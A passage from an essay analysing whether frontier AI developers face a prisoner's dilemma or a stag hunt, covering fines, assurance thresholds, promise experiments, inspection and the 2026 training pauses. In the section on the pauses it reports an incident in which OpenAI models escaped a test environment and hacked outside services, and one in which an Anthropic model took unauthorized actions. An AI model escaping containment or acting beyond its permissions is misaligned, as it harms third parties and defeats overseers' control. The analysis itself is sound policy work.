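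A fine between 1 and 2 therefore turns this dilemma into a stag hunt. With a fine of 1.5, a firm gets 3.5 if it races alone and 0.5 if both race, while restraint still yields 4 if the other firm restrains and 0 if it races. Each firm now wants to restrain if the other does. But if both were racing when the law came into force, neither would gain by stopping alone, and they could go on racing and paying the fine. The law would have removed the temptation to race against a restrained rival, but to work it would still need some way to reassure each firm that the other will stop.

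A fine above 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. *The Manhattan Trap* applies the same standard to commitment devices, arrangements by which a player binds itself. By that standard, a device works if it changes the player's payoffs so that cooperation is best even when the other side defects. A public promise is a relatively weak example, since the only penalty for breaking it is lost credibility or some other social penalty.

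In the stag hunt, T − R is −1, so firms that already restrain need no fine to keep them there. To move firms out of joint racing by fines alone, the government again needs a fine above P − S = 2, so the penalty may have to be as heavy as in the dilemma until the firms change their behaviour. Once they all restrain, the government can remove the fine without giving any firm a reason to race, which it could not do in the dilemma.

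| Fine on racing | Prisoner's dilemma (T = 5) | Stag hunt (T = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only joint racing is stable | Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable |
| 1.5 | Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable | Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable |
| 3 | Only joint restraint is stable | Only joint restraint is stable |
| 3, later removed | The firms go back to racing | The firms can go on restraining |

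Solving the prisoner's dilemma takes a lasting fine above 1, but a temporary fine is enough for the stag hunt, since it can lapse once each firm expects restraint from the other. The table also illustrates Askell and colleagues' point that whatever solves the dilemma solves the stag hunt, while some solutions to the stag hunt don't solve the dilemma.

The numbers 1 and 2 come from payoffs chosen for illustration. *Against racing to AGI* warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers in its own tables beyond their order, and the same applies here. The test needs only the order, because T − R is positive in every prisoner's dilemma and negative in every stag hunt.

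None of the developers' proposals described above sets a date on which the penalties would end. This fits the dilemma slightly better than the stag hunt, but it is weak evidence because legislatures routinely pass permanent laws. A stag-hunt player might also want to keep the fine in reserve, especially if k is small, because new companies will enter the market and each will again raise the question of whether everyone is holding back.

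We would learn more from a developer's reaction to a temporary law. If a firm said it would be content with inspections and fines that expired after a few years, it would be hard to describe as a prisoner's-dilemma player. We would learn less from a firm's opposition to an expiry date, since it might be acting out of temptation or caution.

### Repeated rounds and the winner's prize

So far each firm has chosen once, but real developers choose again with every model. Repeated play can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as shown earlier with Skyrms's method. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the promise of reciprocity, which makes cooperation today more valuable, and the threat of retaliation, which makes betrayal less valuable.

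In the earlier example, with a 0.6 chance of another round, a firm that races while its rival holds back gains T − R = 1 at once. Its rival then races too, so the firm loses 2 in every later round, for an expected total loss of 3. Retaliation works like a fine of 3 that the firms impose on each other. But it deters a firm from racing only if its rival would otherwise have held back, so joint racing remains stable, as in a stag hunt.

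This private fine grows with the number of rounds the firms expect to play. If the chance of another round is d, the expected loss is 2d/(1 − d), which exceeds the immediate gain of 1 only if d is above one third. At 0.3, the expected loss is about 0.86, and the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Firms can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in each round but a stag hunt over the repeated game as a whole.

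Repetition also changes the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, but there the reason is that the risk a player creates for itself by developing unsafely builds up over the race. Unsafe development gives the higher payoff in every round, but once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, two safe players have a higher expected total payoff than two unsafe ones, and the one-round deadlock becomes a social dilemma.

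A winner-take-all prize weakens the effect of retaliation. Suppose that a firm can gain an unbeatable lead by racing for one round while its rival holds back. That lead is worth 12 and ends the contest, while continued joint restraint is worth 10, as before. The firm now prefers to race, and its rival never gets a chance to retaliate. Hunter Ash, an opponent of slowing down quoted in the blog post, says, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement would be extremely unstable in a tight race to superintelligence, because either side could break out too easily.

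*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies this effect in a simulated population. Pairs of players race through a fixed number of rounds, earning a small benefit in each and a large prize at the end. Unsafe players move faster, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Some players always act safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Over time, players imitate the strategies that earn more.

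In long races, where the benefits from each round outweigh the final prize, the safe players and the copiers took over. In short races with a large prize, unsafe players dominated unless disaster was very likely. Adding the copiers to these short races made no difference overall because there were too few rounds for reciprocity to matter.

For short races in which unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, Han and colleagues found three zones. If the risk of disaster is below 33%, everyone does better by racing, as in a deadlock game. If it is above 78%, players choose safety on their own, and regulation has no effect. Between those figures, everyone would do better if all played safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway. They call this the dilemma zone and conclude that regulation is needed there.

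But only part of that zone is a prisoner's dilemma. A simplified version of the model that counts only the final prize reproduces both boundaries. With a prize of 1 and a risk of 70%, two safe players get 0.5 each, and two unsafe players get about 0.23 each. A player who is unsafe against a safe opponent gets 0.45, and the safe opponent gets nothing. Safety is the best reply to safety, so this is a stag hunt. Unsafe play still spreads, because a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to play safe or unsafe expects 0.25 from safety and about 0.34 from unsafe play. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk falls below about 67%. By the model's standard, some stag hunts therefore need regulation.

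AI development may not have a finish line. In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered the case for one speculative and thought the race might go on indefinitely, with companies competing to stay ahead. They added that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a one-shot game, which would give developers less reason to cooperate.

Rapid progress is also one of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down. He believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its own successors. If he is right, a firm that defects has less to fear from retaliation, which makes the game more like a prisoner's dilemma. But he also fears that the same process could outpace people's ability to control AI. A greater risk of losing control makes racing alone less attractive and the game more like a stag hunt.

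## Why mistrustful players in a stag hunt may want an enforcer

The developers' lobbying implies that they either face prisoner's dilemma incentives or are in a stag hunt and do not trust each other. In a stag hunt, a developer that sincerely prefers joint restraint may still race even when it thinks its rival will probably hold back, and it may be willing to give up a good deal to have an enforcer.

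### How sure a developer has to be

Let q be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will restrain. In the stag hunt table, A gets 4 from restraint if B restrains and 0 if B races, so it expects 4q. If A races, it expects 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is the better choice when 4q is greater than 2 + q, which means when q is above 2/3. This is A's assurance threshold. For any stag hunt it is

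q* = (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

A developer loses P − S if it restrains while its rival races, and R − T if it races while its rival restrains. Here those losses are 2 and 1, so A restrains only if it puts the chance of B's restraint above two-thirds. If it puts that chance at 60%, it races.

A fine f on racing reduces both T and P by f, so the threshold becomes (2 − f)/3. A fine of 1 lowers it to 1/3, and A will restrain even if it thinks B is somewhat more likely to race than not. A fine can help a great deal without removing either equilibrium. In the stag hunt, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable with no fine and with a fine of 1.5, but the fine lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/6.

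Suppose an enforcer could guarantee that both developers show restraint, so that each gets 4 minus the cost k of the scheme. A's gain from this depends on how much it trusts B.

| Chance that B restrains | A's better choice without an enforcer | A's expected payoff | Value of the enforcer before subtracting k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Race | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | Race | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | Restrain | 3.2 | 0.8 |
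| 95% | Restrain | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 100% | Restrain | 4 | 0 |

If k is 0.5, A wants the enforcer unless it is at least 87.5% sure that B will restrain itself. Between 67% and 87.5%, A would restrain itself voluntarily but still ask for a law, to avoid the risk of ending up with 0. The claim that a firm in a stag hunt has no use for an enforcer is therefore true only of firms that are at least 87.5% sure of each other's restraint.

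Racing is also safer in a more formal sense, called risk dominance, which the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the better reply to a rival that is equally likely to race or hold back. Against such a rival, A expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so joint racing is risk-dominant, although joint restraint is payoff-dominant, meaning it is the better equilibrium for both. Any fine for racing above 0.5 would make restraint risk-dominant too.

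More rivals make the problem worse. Suppose A has four rivals, and if any one of them races, A gets 0 for holding back and 2 for racing. A then needs a two-thirds chance that all four will restrain. If they decide independently, each has to be about 90% reliable, since 0.9⁴ is roughly 2/3. If each is 80% reliable, the chance that all four restrain is only 41%. A fine of 1 for racing would lower the required reliability to 76%. Independence is a harsh assumption, though, because developers watch each other and probably move together to some extent. If the four always acted alike, 67% reliability would be enough even without a fine.

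### What a promise is worth

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking can fail to cure mistrust in a game like this one. If A intends to restrain, it wants B to restrain too, since it then gets 4 instead of 0. If A intends to race, it still wants B to restrain, since it then gets 3 instead of 2. A will therefore promise restraint whatever it intends, so an agreement of this kind, in Aumann's words, "conveys no information about what the players will do".

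The argument holds only if T is greater than P, as it is in both of the developers' tables. If a hare were worth the same whatever the others did, a hunter who planned to leave would gain nothing by lying about it.

Aumann's argument helped change Harsanyi's mind. Harsanyi's theory with Selten had given priority to the equilibrium that is better for everyone, but by 1995 he wanted to rely on risk dominance alone, according to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000). The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin also thought the argument had merit, but suspected that talk would help anyway.

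*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997; journal version 2001) tested Aumann's argument on 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. Each played one of two games for money, for ten rounds, with a new opponent in each. Choosing Red was like restraint and choosing Blue was like racing. In half of the sessions, both players first announced by computer which colour they intended to choose, but they didn't have to keep to it. Aumann's argument applies only to Game II, where a player who chooses Blue gains if the other chooses Red.

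| | Game I | Game II |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Red (R) | 1000 | 1000 |
| Blue against Red (T) | 800 | 900 |
| Both choose Blue (P) | 800 | 700 |
| Red against Blue (S) | 0 | 0 |
| Assurance threshold | 80% | 87.5% |
| Both chose Red, no announcements | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both chose Red, with announcements | 70% | 18.5% |
| Both kept an agreement on Red | 137 of 148 times | 32 of 130 times |

The two games have slightly different thresholds, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because people played them in much the same way when they could not communicate. People also made similar announcements in both games, but they kept their word much more often in Game I. After both players had announced Red, a player chose Red 96% of the time in Game I and 50% of the time in Game II.

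In Game II, announcements raised the overall share of Red choices from 19% to 42%. But a player needed to be 87.5% sure that the other would choose Red and had grounds to be only 50% sure, so the most profitable policy was to promise Red and choose Blue. A 50% chance would also be too low for our two developers, who need 2/3. If a fine of 1 had lowered their threshold to 1/3, 50% would be enough, so a modest penalty could make promises worth acting on, provided that people still kept them half the time.

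Charness got nearly the opposite result in Barcelona. One player in each pair wrote a message saying which move they intended to make, and then both chose. In three versions of Aumann's game, both players cooperated after 282 of 315 promises to cooperate. In the version with an assurance threshold of 2/3, they did so after 100 of 112. Without messages, both players cooperated only 13% to 21% of the time.

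Why the two experiments disagree is unclear. Charness used one-way messages, but two-way messages had worked better in an earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues. The order of events seems to matter, since senders came closer to Aumann's prediction when Charness made them choose their move before writing the message. A developer that promises restraint after committing the money and chips for its next model is in a similar position to those senders.

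Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which 79% of senders promised to cooperate. Both players cooperated after only 1 of 71 promises. If this carries over to companies, promises may work fairly well among firms with stag hunt payoffs and hardly at all among firms with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. A firm that hears a promise may not know which kind of firm is making it.

Evidence of what a player has done is harder to fake than a promise. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares talk with seeing another player's past actions in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken. It reports that seeing past actions works better than talk in games where talk should not be credible.

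### Larger groups

The best-known evidence about larger groups comes from experiments that John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published in 1990, which Crawford (1991) describes in detail in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without communicating. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents times their own. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned 10 cents.

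This is a stag hunt in which the least cooperative player decides the result. If we consider only the highest and lowest efforts, a student should choose 7 when the chance that all the others will too is above one half. In a group of this size, each of the others must then be about 95% likely to choose 7.

Students in the large groups started with widely varying efforts but quickly lowered them. Within ten rounds, 72% had reached the lowest effort. In pairs that stayed together, 90% of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Players who changed partners every round showed no clear trend. A handful of frontier developers that deal with each other for years are more like the fixed pairs than the large groups, though they have far more at stake than a dollar.

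Another part of the experiment raises a doubt about temporary penalties. The researchers made effort free for several rounds, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7, and by the fifth round 96% of the students chose it. After the researchers restored the original cost, 84% were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds.

A temporary fine is enough for stag hunters only if each firm expects the others to go on restraining after it lapses, and restraint under a fine is weak evidence of what they will do without one. The students may have learned only that others cooperate when it costs nothing. (They had also seen cooperation fail once before, which may have made them quicker to give up.)

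Coordination was less fragile when the researchers made earnings depend on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Groups settled at whatever the median had been in the first round, and one uncooperative player could not lower the whole group's effort. *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's survey of this kind of experiment, concludes that coordination failure is probably the exception in the laboratory.

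Penalties can also help in the harder version of the game. In *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval (2012) let players fine each other after each round. Most groups coordinated badly at first and did substantially better once fines were possible. The players fined each other directly, which AI developers could hardly do, so the result supports a government enforcer only indirectly.

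### Doubt about a rival's motives

Unlike the players in these laboratory games, developers cannot see each other's payoffs. A stag hunter may therefore suspect that its rival would race even if the rival were certain that the stag hunter would hold back.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studies this kind of suspicion between states in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A state can prove that it wants cooperation by making a gesture that leaves it exposed, if the gesture is too risky for a state planning to exploit its rival to imitate. Kydd calls this reassurance. The gesture is a costly signal, unlike the promises in the experiments, which were cheap talk.

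Suppose that half of all developers are stag hunters (T = 3), half have dilemma payoffs (T = 5), and nobody can tell them apart. In a single round, a stag hunter would race, because a 50% chance of meeting another stag hunter is below its threshold. Now suppose that the contest between A and B has two rounds, that the first carries 60% of the stakes, and that two developers that both restrain in the first trust each other in the second.

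A stag hunter expects a total payoff of 2.4 if it holds back in the first round and 2.3 if it races. A developer with dilemma payoffs expects 2.9 if it races at once and 2.6 if it pretends to be a stag hunter and races later. Each does better by acting according to its type, so each knows the other's type after the first round.

If the first step carries 20% of the stakes, the developer with dilemma payoffs expects 3.2 from pretending to cooperate and 2.3 from racing immediately, so restraint in that round doesn't distinguish it from a stag hunter. If the first step carries 90%, the stag hunter expects 2.1 from restraint and 2.45 from racing, so it won't show restraint first.

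This could be a serious problem in AI. If most of the commercial and strategic value comes from the last stages, when systems can largely build their successors, then delaying an earlier model is a small first step that an insincere firm could copy while giving up little. How much developers have given up through pledges and pauses is a separate question.

Even a little doubt about other players' motives can spread until none of them cooperates. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model two countries that each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each country almost certainly prefers that neither does, but there is a small chance that it wants the weapons whatever the other does. Under some conditions, in the only equilibrium, both countries are certain to acquire them.

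Suppose each developer faces one rival drawn at random. Ten percent of developers have dilemma payoffs and always race. The rest are stag hunters, with assurance thresholds spread evenly from 20% to 100%. At most 90% of developers can restrain, so the stag hunters with thresholds above 90% race. That leaves about 79% restraining, so those with thresholds above 79% race too. The share restraining keeps falling, to 66%, 52%, 36%, 18% and finally zero.

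A fine of 1 lowered the threshold in our example by 33 percentage points. If it does the same for all these stag hunters, restraint recovers even after everyone has started to race. The share of developers showing restraint rises to 15%, then 32%, 51%, 72% and 90%, when only those with dilemma payoffs are still racing. The collapse depends on how the thresholds are spread, however. If every stag hunter had a threshold of 2/3, a 10% chance of meeting a determined racer would not lead any of them to race.

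Baliga and Sjöström also found that talk can produce an equilibrium in which an arms race is very unlikely, if countries that always want the weapons are rare enough. So their model doesn't show that mistrust always needs an enforcer.

### One rival with dilemma payoffs

If the suspicion is correct and a stag hunter knows its only rival has dilemma payoffs, it will race too. One such rival can also lead a whole group to race. Suppose four developers have T = 3 and a fifth has T = 5, and that a single racer again spoils restraint. All five race and get 2 each, though even the developer with T = 5 would have preferred the 4 from joint restraint.

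A lasting fine slightly above 1 would make the holdout prefer restraint as long as the other four showed restraint. The four would never have to pay the fine, so the law would cost them only k. They therefore have a good reason to ask for penalties even though they aren't tempted to abandon restraint themselves.

Five stag hunters could all race even if there is no holdout among them, because each suspects that one of the others is a holdout. If each developer sees a 10% chance that any given rival has dilemma payoffs, each puts the chance that all four rivals are stag hunters at about 66%, just under the threshold.

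This argument depends on whether one company that keeps racing can spoil restraint for the rest. Amodei assumes it can when he warns about "the defection of one company", and that seems plausible for a company near the frontier. But a company two years behind might not harm the others for some time, and their position would then be closer to the experiment with the median.

### Racing when rivals can see each other

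In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change course when they see what the other is doing, as real developers can. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents things like alignment research and institutional preparedness, rises at a speed g between 0 and 1. The risk of disaster may increase as the leading firm gets further above this threshold. Fudenberg and Koh call restraint "pacing", and in its simplest form both firms advance along the threshold at speed g.

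A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If its rival is racing anyway, a firm that races instead of pacing sees its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two gains with the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous racing is.

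One of their examples uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the boundaries between low, moderate and high risk at 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms earn more from joint racing than from joint pacing, so they are in a deadlock and neither would want an enforcer. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Only the region between them resembles a stag hunt, so a firm in this model that sincerely asks for an enforcer is probably in that region.

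With an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level each get 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, relative to their initial profits. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm with a small lead that slows to the safe speed. If its rival catches up and keeps racing, the firm starts racing again and ends up with 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced all along. If the rival starts pacing when it catches up, the same formulas give the firm about 0.370.

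Slowing down is then worth the risk if the chance that the rival will join in is more than about 17%. This threshold is far below 2/3 because the firm can see that its rival is still racing and respond before it has lost much. In this example, a stag hunter would keep racing only if it mistrusted its rival very deeply.

The results change when firms can hide their progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's version with a delay, a firm's new capability affects profits and risk only once its rival can see it, and a firm that secretly builds a lead keeps it after the rival finds out. The table applies their formula to a case with the same α, β and g and a constant hazard of 0.75 above the safety threshold.

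| Delay before a rival can see | Joint pacing (R) | Secret racing against a pacing rival (T) | Joint racing (P) | Order of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.380 | 0.364 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.364 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma at a delay of about 0.27. Beyond that, both firms still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each gains by cheating. Secrecy alone causes the change, since the firms, their profits and the danger stay the same. The numbers are only illustrative, so we can't use them to estimate how many months of secrecy would have this effect on real developers.

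Inspection can therefore change the firms' incentives as well as calm a nervous firm. Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the delay. If evaluators shorten it enough, cheating stops being profitable and the firms are back in a stag hunt without any fine. If the hazard is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay, but if it is low enough to cause a deadlock, no amount of openness will make the firms pace.

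### How people behave in an artificial AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) offers some evidence of how people respond to a rival's conduct. Pairs of people recruited online acted as companies in a technology race of at least five rounds. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps, and the player who got furthest won 100 points. A winner who had always developed unsafely had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

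The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. The 10% group chose it 64% of the time. People's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

The clearest pattern came from an unplanned analysis. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high in the round after a rival had chosen it. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, because the effect of a player's position in the race varied with the statistical model and was barely significant at best.

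The experiment's main pattern need not reflect mistrust, because the players had other reasons to race. Each round on its own was a deadlock, not a stag hunt, and only the winner faced the danger. The researchers also warn that their figures don't establish cause and effect. At most, the experiment suggests that one player's racing encourages another's, as it would among mistrustful stag hunters.

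### What inspection could cure and what needs a penalty

If developers are in a stag hunt and worry only that their rivals are racing in secret, inspection could be enough. It would have to cover models that a company uses internally, and rivals would have to learn the result. An inspector who reports only to a government does little to reassure competitors, unless the government publishes at least whether each company passed.

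Inspection is less useful when every developer is already racing, because it would confirm that each is right to race. Each firm needs a reason to expect the others to stop when it does, and a law that takes effect for all of them on the same day could provide one. Lifting the law's penalties early would be risky, given the students who stopped cooperating when cooperation began to cost them something again.

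If one developer is a true holdout, inspection can even do harm. Suppose four developers are restraining themselves because they mistakenly believe the fifth is too. An inspector who exposes the fifth gives the other four good reason to race. All five will show restraint only if something changes the holdout's payoffs or takes away its choice.

The developers' complaints point to different remedies. OpenAI doesn't know what standards its rivals follow, so inspection might be enough for it. Amodei fears a single defector, and if that company would race whatever it knew about the others, a penalty would be needed. In that case, the company with prisoner's dilemma payoffs might be a competitor that has never asked for a law.

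## How far voluntary restraint among developers has held

Frontier developers have had several chances to restrain themselves without an enforcer. An early one came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that studies threats to human survival, published a letter calling on every lab to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Developers have since tried promises, inspection and pauses of their own.

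### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it withdrew the promise in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

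The original promise applied whatever rivals did, so in the tables it committed Anthropic to a payoff of 0 whenever the others raced. The new condition is easier to honor because a developer that is far ahead loses less by holding back alone. If a lead raised S from 0 to 1.5 in the stag hunt, the assurance threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. If it raised S above 2, restraint would be the better reply even to a rival that was certain to race. The same is true in the prisoner's dilemma, so the condition does not show which game Anthropic thinks it is in.

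Anthropic came closer to describing a stag hunt in a June essay that Felstead quotes, writing that it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is almost the definition of a stag hunter. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter post critical of Anthropic, calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." A firm with prisoner's dilemma payoffs could safely write the same sentence, since it would never have to act on it unless its rivals stopped too.

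Withdrawing a promise can also do harm. A stag hunter that put the chance of Anthropic's restraint at 70%, just above its threshold for holding back, would start to race if the new policy lowered its estimate to 60%. But Anthropic's rivals were probably racing already, so the practical effect may have been small.

### Evaluators and the White House accord

The promise to admit embedded evaluators has held up better. Anthropic made it on 12 September without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI soon matched it, as expected in a stag hunt with sequential moves. By the end of November, Amodei had reported that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators.

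Amodei attributes companies' copying of each other's safety practices to competition for staff more than to trust. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail", and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top". But a company that wants to hire good researchers would copy a practice that required little sacrifice even in a prisoner's dilemma, so the matching pledges are poor evidence of a stag hunt.

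Neither company promised to slow down. Evaluators can make a company's work more visible, which matters a good deal if secrecy is what makes cheating worthwhile, but a developer can still race while being evaluated. Evaluators also still have less access than employees, which thezvi attributes to the intellectual property that even a well-meaning lab has to protect.

The widest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

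The text probably requires little of the six companies that signed it, since they all accepted it despite having such different views. It leaves their payoffs unchanged, apart from some embarrassment for a company that ignores it, so a company that intended to race had no reason to refuse to sign. The signatures of Meta and Nvidia, which had not joined the calls for regulation, may therefore offer little reassurance.

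### The pauses of 2026

Promises and inspection at most prepare for restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work, and their leaders cited this when they called for tighter rules on 30 November, as Grande (2026) reported. The relevant stages of training are pretraining, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data, and reinforcement learning, in which it then practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

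| When | Developer | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Limited code execution returned fairly quickly, other work case by case |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Work on the model Astra that did not meet new security rules | Compliant work continued; release began on 3 September |
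| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Smaller-scale training continued; the largest run went ahead from 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks; new product features | Teams returned to normal work after meeting security criteria |
| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models; the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Training to resume once OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
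| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research continued; pretraining planned for January |

OpenAI's first pause followed the July incident in which its models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security work was very costly and delayed frontier research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered.

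But much research continued despite the pause. A later Fortune article (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

Anthropic's summer pause also followed a security failure. Two incidents had come to light in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its old job. Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

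The summer pauses may have overlapped, but the companies apparently did not coordinate them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic revealed its own pause about two weeks later. If that pause had already begun, each company was holding back some of its training without being able to count on the other to do the same. In a stag hunt, this is a poor way to cooperate because neither player reassures the other.

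By contrast, no incident prompted the November delay, according to a statement by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and better protection for the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. The company also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors.

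Not all of Anthropic's competitors joined it in holding back. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic had also been releasing models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### Why a developer might pause alone

In both games, a developer whose rival races earns 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. The payoff tables must therefore leave out something that mattered to OpenAI and Anthropic.

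The most obvious omission is the damage an unsafe model can do to its own developer. Suppose a developer that races without better safeguards faces an expected private loss of h. Racing when its rival also races is then worth 2 − h, and if h is above 2, restraint is better whatever the rival does. This resembles the high-risk case in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The summer pauses fit this explanation well. The companies paused after security failures, used the time for security work, and applied their own criteria to decide when that work could end. Rivals' behaviour had no visible influence on these decisions. Even the November delay protected something of great private value to Anthropic, because a competitor that stole its weights would gain much of its lead. A firm may take such precautions whether it and its rivals are in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or no strategic game.

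The private loss need not be large if the pause is short. If a developer's payoffs build up evenly over a year, six weeks of restraint against a racing rival lowers its payoff by 2 × 6/52, or about 0.23, and two weeks lowers it by about 0.08. The developer would then break even if the pause prevented that much loss from accidents and thefts.

Both companies say that restraint set them back more than this. OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But Amodei also concedes that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, and both companies have an interest in making their restraint look like a large sacrifice.

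Earlier in the year, Anthropic may have given up more by holding Mythos back from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", which makes it harder to explain as a precaution that required little sacrifice.

Legal liability also gives developers a self-interested reason for restraint. Amodei says existing law already makes companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A developer whose models had hacked other companies would have found it hard to argue that it was being careful if it had kept training in the same way. The government may also have influenced OpenAI's plan to delay Astra. OpenAI told the administration about the plan, and a White House official described it as voluntary, but the administration had already restricted access to an Anthropic model that summer.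 If OpenAI delayed the release because it expected officials to block it, it was responding to the threat of enforcement.

The pauses might also have been signals to rivals. But a costly signal has to be visible, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its public share offering provides some outside evidence, because it mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so even this critic believes the company moved something in its schedule.

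The signal also has to require a sacrifice that an insincere developer would not make. In the earlier two-round example, a developer with dilemma payoffs stops pretending only when the first round carries more than half of the stakes. A six-week delay falls far short of that unless the race is nearly over. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, objects that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. He has a point, because reassigning more than 100 people for a long time would be a stronger signal than a new date, if rivals could check that it had happened.

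Costs to the developers themselves probably explain most of the summer pauses. The motives for the November delay seem more mixed, since Amodei presents it partly as a way to show that Anthropic believes in the rules it wants. A good test of whether developers in a stag hunt can reassure each other would require one of them to slow down in a way its rivals could verify, and to leave them time to respond. Neither the summer pauses nor the November delay meets that standard.

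### Antitrust law as a barrier to agreement

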